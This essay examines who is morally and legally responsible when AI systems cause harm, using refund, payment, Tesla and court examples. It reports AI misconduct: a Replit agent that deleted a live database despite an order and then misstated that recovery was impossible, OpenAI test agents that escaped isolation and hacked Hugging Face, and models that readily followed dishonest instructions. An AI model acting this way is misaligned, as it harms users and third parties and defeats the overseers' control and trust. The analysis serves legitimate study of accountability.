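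Goetze uses the term "moral entanglement" for a relationship in which it is unclear where a person's own agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. AI developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, design the reward and decide when training is complete. If a system does harm, they should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where possible, and change the system or the way they build such systems.

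Goetze explains convincingly why a developer still owes something for harm it didn't foresee, but is less convincing about how much each person owes. He makes the duty stronger when the connection is more important to the person's identity, so an engineer whose job is central to their identity would owe a victim more than a colleague who does the same work for the salary. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, offer more practical grounds: a person may be responsible because they were at fault, could have prevented the harm, or benefit from the activity. They also point out that someone who can't fix a problem may still have a duty to report it.

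Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. Some would even extend these practices to the machine. Goetze discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that a system trained by reinforcement learning might respond to something like praise and blame, but answers that adjusting such a system is more like retraining a dangerous dog than blaming a person. That seems right for current systems, so premise 3 still holds.

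### Whether a gap would be a problem

Even if the argument for a responsibility gap succeeds, the gap may be less alarming than it sounds. Peter Königs argued in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that those who worry about such gaps have not adequately explained when they occur or why they would be bad. For example, if the worry is that victims will go without help, an insurance fund could pay them even if no one is found responsible.

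Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps would be welcome. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients will do something terrible to one of them, whatever the doctor decides. Letting a machine choose might spare the doctor a heavy burden. But somebody still has to decide what the machine should count in a patient's favour, so part of the burden would move to that person. Danaher's argument also doesn't help with mistakes like the boots refusal, where there was a right answer and the assistant got it wrong.

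The table matches each reply to the part of the argument it challenges.

| Reply | What it challenges |
|---|---|
| Foreseeing the kind of harm is enough | Premise 2: nobody could foresee the harm |
| Choosing to deploy a system gives control over the risk | Premise 2: nobody had control |
| People remain in charge of what the machine does | Premise 2: nobody had control |
| Developers have duties even without fault | The step from "nobody deserves blame" to "nobody is responsible" |
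| A gap may be harmless or even welcome | The assumption that the conclusion is a problem |

### Many hands

The more people shape an AI system, the harder it is to believe that nobody controls it, but each person's share may look too small to justify blame. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. Goetze describes the same difficulty in AI companies, where teams make most decisions and programmers work far from the eventual harm.

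One useful test is whether a person could have prevented the harm. None of the thousands of shops whose 30-day policies were in the training text could have done so alone. But suppose the refusal reached the customer only because the developer released the model without a proper test, the manager skipped a trial run and nobody read the complaints. The person responsible for any one of these failures could have prevented the refusal. It would make little sense to give each a third of the blame, because adding a fourth careless person would not make the other three less careless.

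Germani and Spitale write that responsibility for what AI produces is distributed among developers, institutions, users and societies, but that this does not dilute it. This is true for people who each had a real chance to prevent a harm, but not for the thousands who each made a tiny contribution without knowing how anyone would use it.

### Who answers for the boots

In the refund example, the assistant used the familiar 30-day period without opening the policy page, and no employee read its reply. The table covers the people involved.

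| Person | What they controlled | What they could foresee | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of another shop's policy | Their own text | Nothing about this assistant | Nothing |
| Data worker who rated replies | A few ratings among thousands | Very little | Honest, careful ratings |
| Developer's engineers | Training, tests and the description of the model | That the model sometimes guesses a rule instead of checking it | Tests, a clear warning and improvements |
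| Shop manager | Whether to use the assistant, what it may decide and how customers can appeal | That some refusals would be wrong | An explanation, the refund and a change to the system |
| Employee who reads complaints | Whether to pass them on | That the same mistake keeps happening | A report to the manager |
| Customer | The request, which was accurate | Nothing relevant | Nothing |

The manager owes the customer the refund regardless, but how much blame the manager deserves depends on how the shop tested and ran the assistant. If the shop tested it, found few errors and gave customers an easy way to reach a person, the refusal may be an honest mistake that calls for an apology and little blame. A manager who skipped the tests to save a week was careless. A manager who kept the assistant running after 20 complaints about the same error, because the refusals saved money, comes close to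 cheating customers on purpose.

Responsibility also depends on what the developer told the shop. Sparrow notes that when a manufacturer makes a system's limits clear, responsibility passes to those who use it anyway. A developer that warned shops to make the assistant check the policy page has done much of its duty. A developer that advertised reliable refund decisions, knowing that the model often guesses, would deserve much of the blame, perhaps more than a small shop that believed the advertisement.

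The employee who reads complaints illustrates the duty to report that Custers and colleagues describe. They can't retrain the model or rewrite the prompt, but may be the first to notice a pattern in the complaints. If the employee tells the manager and the manager does nothing, the employee bears little further responsibility.

### How people divide blame

Experiments can test whether people see a responsibility gap, though they can't settle who deserves blame. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) asked participants to judge wrongful actions by AI systems and robots, along with the people and organisations that might have to answer for them. Participants held a supervisor less responsible when the system was completely autonomous than when the supervisor was overseeing it, but they held the other parties more responsible, so responsibility shifted rather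 than disappeared.

Participants also wanted to punish the machines, although they doubted that this would deter anyone or satisfy the wish for retribution. Wanting to punish a machine is therefore weak evidence that it deserves punishment.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues had participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a backup driver shared control, with a human or a machine in each role. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. The researchers warn that the public may therefore react too mildly to faults in automated cars.

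### Dishonesty by delegation

People can also use a machine to distance themselves from something they want it to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies that tested this with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

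About 95% of participants were honest when they made the reports themselves. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75% were honest. In another version, they set a dial between accuracy and profit and left the machine to work out what to report, and only 12% to 16% chose full honesty. Cheating also increased when participants could steer the machine by choosing its training data.

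The stakes were tiny, and some participants may not have thought of turning a dial towards profit as lying. But that is part of the danger, because a vague goal lets people get a dishonest result without spelling it out. A manager who tells the assistant to "keep refunds low" can foresee that it may refuse valid claims, even though the order doesn't say so. The vague wording does not excuse the manager, who may even have chosen it because it was vague.

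Participants also wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. They did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit bans on cheating in the particular task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An employee who refuses to cheat customers can stop a bad order, so a company that replaces that employee with an obedient model removes a safeguard and should be held responsible for doing so.

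### Credit for good results and blame for bad ones

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that people who use AI may deserve less credit for a good result than if they had done the work themselves, but can still be fully blamed for a bad one. Suppose an employee asks a model to answer a customer and sends the reply without reading it. She has done nothing impressive if the reply is excellent, but she has been careless if it wrongly refuses a refund.

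The difference between credit and blame makes sense because credit for an achievement usually requires skill or effort, while a person can be careless just by skipping something easy. Even without AI, a manager who signs a colleague's report unread can be blamed for its errors but not credited for its strengths. Goetze, by contrast, holds that responsibility for good and for harm "stand or fall together", and thinks developers can take some credit for what their systems do, as proud parents do for their children. The two views are compatible if the parents' pride is different from credit for having done the work.

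Earp and colleagues tested part of the claim in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text with a standard language model, with a model trained on that person's own earlier writing, or without AI. They generally gave more credit for a beneficial text when the person had used the personalised model rather than the standard one. The choice of model made no significant difference to blame for a harmful text, with a partial exception among Chinese participants.

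These results describe what people think, and "full blame" is too strong as a general rule. In 2025 Jason Lemkin told a Replit coding agent he was trying out not to touch his live data. According to Medsker and Virmani, it wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. Lemkin had little reason to expect that the agent would ignore a clear order. Replit was in a better position to prevent the loss, and afterwards it announced automatic separation of test and live data.

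Jarred Sumner deserves little credit for Claude's mathematics on the Riemann hypothesis, but he deserves some for choosing the problem and insisting on a second attempt. If Claude's subagents had broken into someone's computers along the way, how much he was to blame would have depended on what access they had, who had given it to them, and whether there had been any warning that they might misuse it.

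## How the law assigns liability for what an AI system does

The customer with the 38-day-old boots can get a refund without proving that anyone deserves blame. The shop promised to accept returns for 45 days, so the refusal breaks the contract of sale, no matter who or what wrote it. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, and a court can often order a company to pay without deciding who was morally at fault.

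Harder cases involve people who had no such promise, like a pedestrian in the path of a self-steering car or a firm hacked by another company's AI agents. Courts mostly decide these cases using doctrines much older than AI.

### Negligence, defective products and the acts of others

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. Skipping a precaution is careless if

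B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the refund assistant wrongly refuses about 60 customers a month, as the shop's trial suggested, and each loses $100, the expected loss is $6,000 a month. If software that compares each refusal with the policy page costs $500 a month and would catch nearly all the errors, the shop is careless not to use it. The formula wouldn't require the shop to pay employees $20,000 a month to do the same job. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but they weigh the same things.

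Negligence is hard to prove against an AI developer because most of the evidence about its tests and known faults is in its own files. Product liability avoids part of this problem because a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took great care. The defect can be a fault in a single item, a flaw in the design or a missing warning. But in the United States, a claimant who challenges a design often has to show that a safer one was practical, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot service Character.AI to proceed.

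Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, and a person or company is liable for what its agents do with its authority. In this branch of law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, so an "AI agent" doesn't count as one. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This can help victims, because an employer may escape liability if an employee does something entirely unconnected with the job, but a company can't use that defence for a program.

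When several parties contribute to a loss, courts in many places assign each of them, including the victim, a percentage of the fault. Lawyers call this comparative fault.

### Air Canada, Workday and Tesla

Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about bereavement fares, but also gave him a link to a page with the correct rule. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), notes that the airline blamed Moffatt for not following the link.

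In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was right and another wrong, so it assigned him none of the fault. It awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal applied ordinary negligence law and needed no special rule for AI, though its decision doesn't bind other courts.

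In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a software supplier for discrimination in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions.

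In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let most of the case against Workday continue. She reasoned that if employers had delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, the company (not its software) could be liable as their agent under federal discrimination law. She saw no reason to treat the task differently because software performed it. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies, or how Workday and the employers would share the cost if it does.

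A jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, since he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator. The claimants argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and that Tesla had not warned them adequately. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant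 and don't depend on its share of the fault. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

After Autopilot failed to stop the car, the jury divided the fault between the company that designed the system and the driver who relied on it, assigning no share to Autopilot itself.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system autonomously caused the harm. They may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of "any other person or entity".

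So the shop could argue that the developer had promised the model would always check the policy page, or that the customer had typed the wrong order number, but not that the assistant refused the refund on its own initiative.

The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill because they feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text protects such evidence. One supporter called the bill "a small step". Claimants still have to prove every part of their case, and the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with the banned argument.

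The step may be even smaller, because a company that can't argue that "the AI did it" can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. The second argument is legitimate, since foreseeability matters in any negligence case, but a judge will sometimes find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Dividing a $1 million loss

Suppose a wholesaler pays its suppliers through a payment company's AI agent, and the agent sends $1 million to a fraudster. The developer of the model had skipped a test that used forged invoices, the payment company had switched off a confirmation step, and the wholesaler had ignored an alert. The table shows two ways to divide the loss, using invented percentages. In the first, a court assigns 40% of the fault to the AI agent. In the second, it assigns none to the agent and divides each of the other shares by 0.6 so that they total 100%.

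| | Share with the machine | Amount | Share without the machine | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | $300,000 | 50% | $500,000 |
| Deployer (the payment company) | 24% | $240,000 | 40% | $400,000 |
| User (the wholesaler) | 6% | $60,000 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Machine | 40% | $400,000 | none | none |

The machine has no money, so under the first division the wholesaler recovers only $540,000 and bears the other $460,000. Under the second, it recovers $900,000. Giving the machine a share therefore costs the wholesaler $360,000 and saves the two companies the same amount.

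A real jury could scale up the shares unevenly. It might ask who was best placed to prevent the machine's mistake. If the developer knew but told nobody that the model often accepted forged invoices, the developer's share could rise well above 50%.

If each defendant owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the wholesaler gets just $400,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the whole $900,000 from the payment company, which then has to pursue the developer for the other $500,000. California keeps joint liability for financial losses, while Florida has largely abolished it. Contracts can also change how much each company finally pays, since a developer's terms may cap what its business customers can claim from it.

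### Rules in the EU and China, and a draft in the US Congress

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional activities. The shop in the boots example would normally be a deployer.

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so if the shop started using its customer-service assistant to rank job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties, such as managing risks and keeping technical documentation. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved that year to postpone most of them until December 2027.

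The AI Act lets regulators impose fines but gives victims no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims will get more help from the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

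The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose evidence it holds, and the court must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is much harder than showing that its own staff didn't foresee it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them.

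But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the boots customer or the wholesaler.

Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have made a company that offers a generative AI service to the public responsible for the service's output as a producer of online content, even if the company accesses the model through another firm's interface. A company that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. These are duties to the state, and people seeking compensation generally rely on the Civil Code.

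In 2025 a man asked a chatbot about a university campus and got a wrong answer. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company behind it for 9,999 yuan in the Hangzhou Internet Court and lost. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and can't make a promise, and that the chatbot's statement did not bind the company. It applied ordinary fault-based liability and found that the company had taken reasonable steps to warn users and improve accuracy, and that the man had not proved a loss.

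Moffatt won on similar principles because he had lost money by relying on an airline's statement about its own fares. Neither decision lets a business avoid liability by treating its chatbot as a separate legal entity. But a company that takes reasonable care is much more likely to avoid liability under a fault-based rule than under the EU's directive.

The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would go further than California's statute by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed such a rule, developers would gain much less by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what their models did.

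### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta further alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents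 during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations in court.

OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its July account. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the company has also called the models' behaviour "unexpected". OpenAI said the test environment was highly isolated. It had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure the full extent of the models' hacking abilities. Both sides agree that the safeguards were off, but they disagree about whether the remaining protection was adequate.

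Harm can be foreseeable even if the way it happens is unexpected. OpenAI may not have guessed which weakness its agents would find or whose computers they would enter, but it was testing how well they could break into systems, and it isolated them because an escape was an obvious risk. The isolation is evidence that OpenAI took some care, and also that it foresaw the kind of harm that followed. The allegation about earlier warning signs is therefore the most serious one, because it implies that OpenAI either knew the isolation had failed and carried on, or missed the signs because its monitoring was poor.

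The two accounts also differ on who noticed the attack. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In its July account, OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. OpenAI's records should show when its staff first knew, which would help a court judge the company's monitoring.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Tucker confirms that the problem is widespread, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. The company's argument is a weak defence, because American courts have accepted since the 1930s that a whole industry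 can be careless, and if every laboratory knew of the problem, the harm was easier to foresee.

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that the public shares, rather than for negligence. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta wants a court to stop the alleged practices, order the return of money that people lost and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations he named, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could instead count violations by, for instance, the number of people OpenAI misled. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter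 more to the company than the penalties.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had already sued OpenAI on September 29. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by "knowingly" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing someone to access them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

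LASST faces two difficulties. The first is that it has to show an injury of its own, since Hugging Face was the victim of the intrusion. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. The second is that LASST has to show OpenAI acted "knowingly". Section 1714.46 removes a defence but doesn't prove what anyone at OpenAI knew, so LASST also alleges that employees or officers knew of the access or were wilfully blind to it.

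### Why a criminal case would be harder

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also requires knowledge or intent. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that nothing indicated the companies had directed their agents to enter other networks. Raj added that even if an agent did something intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intention to its developer.

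Whether AI systems are agents has practical consequences here. Even if a court accepted that OpenAI's agents intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, in the limited sense that they planned it and carried it out, it could not convict them, because they aren't legal persons. To convict OpenAI, prosecutors would normally have to show that a person acting for the company had the required state of mind. So there may be no one to convict for an intrusion that would clearly be a crime if a human hacker had done it.

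Prosecuting recklessness may not fill this gap. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes reckless damage only if someone intentionally accessed the computer without permission. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models in order to commit crimes, which would exclude nearly all accidents in testing.

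Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't intend the tiger to hurt anyone, but knew that it could. This is a good argument for civil liability. Most American states go further and hold the owner of a wild animal liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. Legislators could adopt a similar rule for tests of models with advanced hacking abilities without deciding what the models intended.

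### Other states and the European Commission

Other American states had acted before California. In August, fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI to demand more openness about the intrusion, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over a different kind of harm, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Causation is likely to be harder to prove in these cases than in the Hugging Face intrusion, because a person's own decision comes between the model's words and the injury, whereas the intrusion did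 not require anyone at Hugging Face to follow an agent's advice.

AI companies might prefer Congress to settle the question of liability. According to Tucker, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

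The European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December 2026 and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The EU would keep any fines, so Hugging Face would need a separate claim to recover its losses.

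Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it was running a laboratory test, and the Commission could answer that the agents ended up in a real company's systems. OpenAI says the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, and the exemption fits the prototype better because OpenAI says it never meant to release it.

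### Making the machine a legal person

If an AI system were a legal person, a victim could sue the system itself. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never proposed a law to create it. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that forbid legal personhood for AI.

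Supporters can point to companies, which have no feelings or conscience but can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. An AI system with its own insurance fund could do the same, and a victim wouldn't have to work out which of several firms made the mistake. If the machine in the payment example had $400,000 of its own, the wholesaler would recover $940,000, slightly more than when the machine has no share.

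The danger is that the machine's fund may be too small to cover its share. If the fund held only $50,000, the wholesaler would recover $590,000, while the developer and the payment company would still pay $360,000 less than if the machine had no share. A firm could deliberately give its riskiest system a small fund, much as some businesses put risky activities into companies with few assets. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning against ideas that would let those who profit from AI avoid liability for its consequences.

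The fund's money would have to come from the developer, the deployer or their customers. Legislators could get the same benefit without creating a new legal person by requiring developers and deployers to buy insurance. Damages also give a company a reason to be careful, because its owners want to keep their money. There is little evidence that current AI systems care about money, so making one pay damages would do little to change its behaviour. Fourie's proposal for legal agency avoids the worst of these problems by keeping developers and deployers responsible as well, but then it is unclear what the AI system's own liability adds.

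Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that modern AI systems have "fluid agency", which means that their behaviour is partly random, changes as users interact with them, and adapts to new contexts. The user of a research agent, for example, sets the purpose of a report, but the agent decides which sources to trust and how to weigh them. Mukherjee and Chang argue that it is often impossible in practice to separate the human's contribution from the machine's. When reasonable record-keeping can't separate the two contributions, they want the law to treat them as equivalent. They call this functional equivalence, and stress that it is a practical default and not a claim that people and machines have the same moral standing.

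Their proposal would still assign rights and duties to people and companies. The person who directed a work would own the copyright in all of it, which is more generous than the US Copyright Office's view of prompts. Disputes about what caused a harm would be replaced by strict liability for the enterprise that runs the system, or by no-fault compensation schemes for particular sectors. The wholesaler could then claim from the payment company without proving whether the fault lay in the model, the prompt or the missing confirmation step.

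That would help victims, especially where agents from several firms interact and nobody has kept good records. But Mukherjee and Chang go too far in claiming that only functional equivalence can make the law stable. A court can divide fault without separating human from machine contributions. The jury in the Tesla case asked what McGee and Tesla should each have done differently, and could answer that from evidence about the phone, the road and the design of the system. It didn't have to decide how much of the driving was done by McGee and how much by Autopilot.

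Strict liability and no-fault schemes also give companies different incentives to prevent harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its system does, so it saves money by preventing harm. If every company instead contributes equally to a no-fault compensation fund, most of that incentive disappears. To keep it, contributions would have to rise with the harm each company's systems cause. Somebody would then have to trace each harm to a company, though not to a particular person or line of code.
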